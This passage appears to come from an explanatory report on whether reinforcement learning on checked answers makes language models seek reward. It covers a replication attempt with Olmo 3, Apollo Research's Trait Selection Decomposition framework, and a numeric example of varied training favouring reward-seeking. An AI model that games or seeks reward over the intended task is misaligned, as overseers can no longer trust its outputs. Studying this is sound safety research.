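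Reward-seeking may also depend on the model or the training run. In December 2026, a participant in a training course tried to repeat the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after training on checked answers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear. This single attempt with a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

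Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

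A simplified case shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a narrow habit makes an output 1.5 times as likely after training in one environment and has no effect in nine others, while reward-seeking makes it 1.1 times as likely in all ten. Training only in the first environment favours the narrow habit. With equal training in all ten, the average factors are 1.05 for the habit and 1.1 for reward-seeking, so reward-seeking spreads faster, even though the feedback in each environment is the same. Training can strengthen reward-seeking only if it already appears in some outputs, which depends partly on the text and demonstrations the model was trained on earlier.
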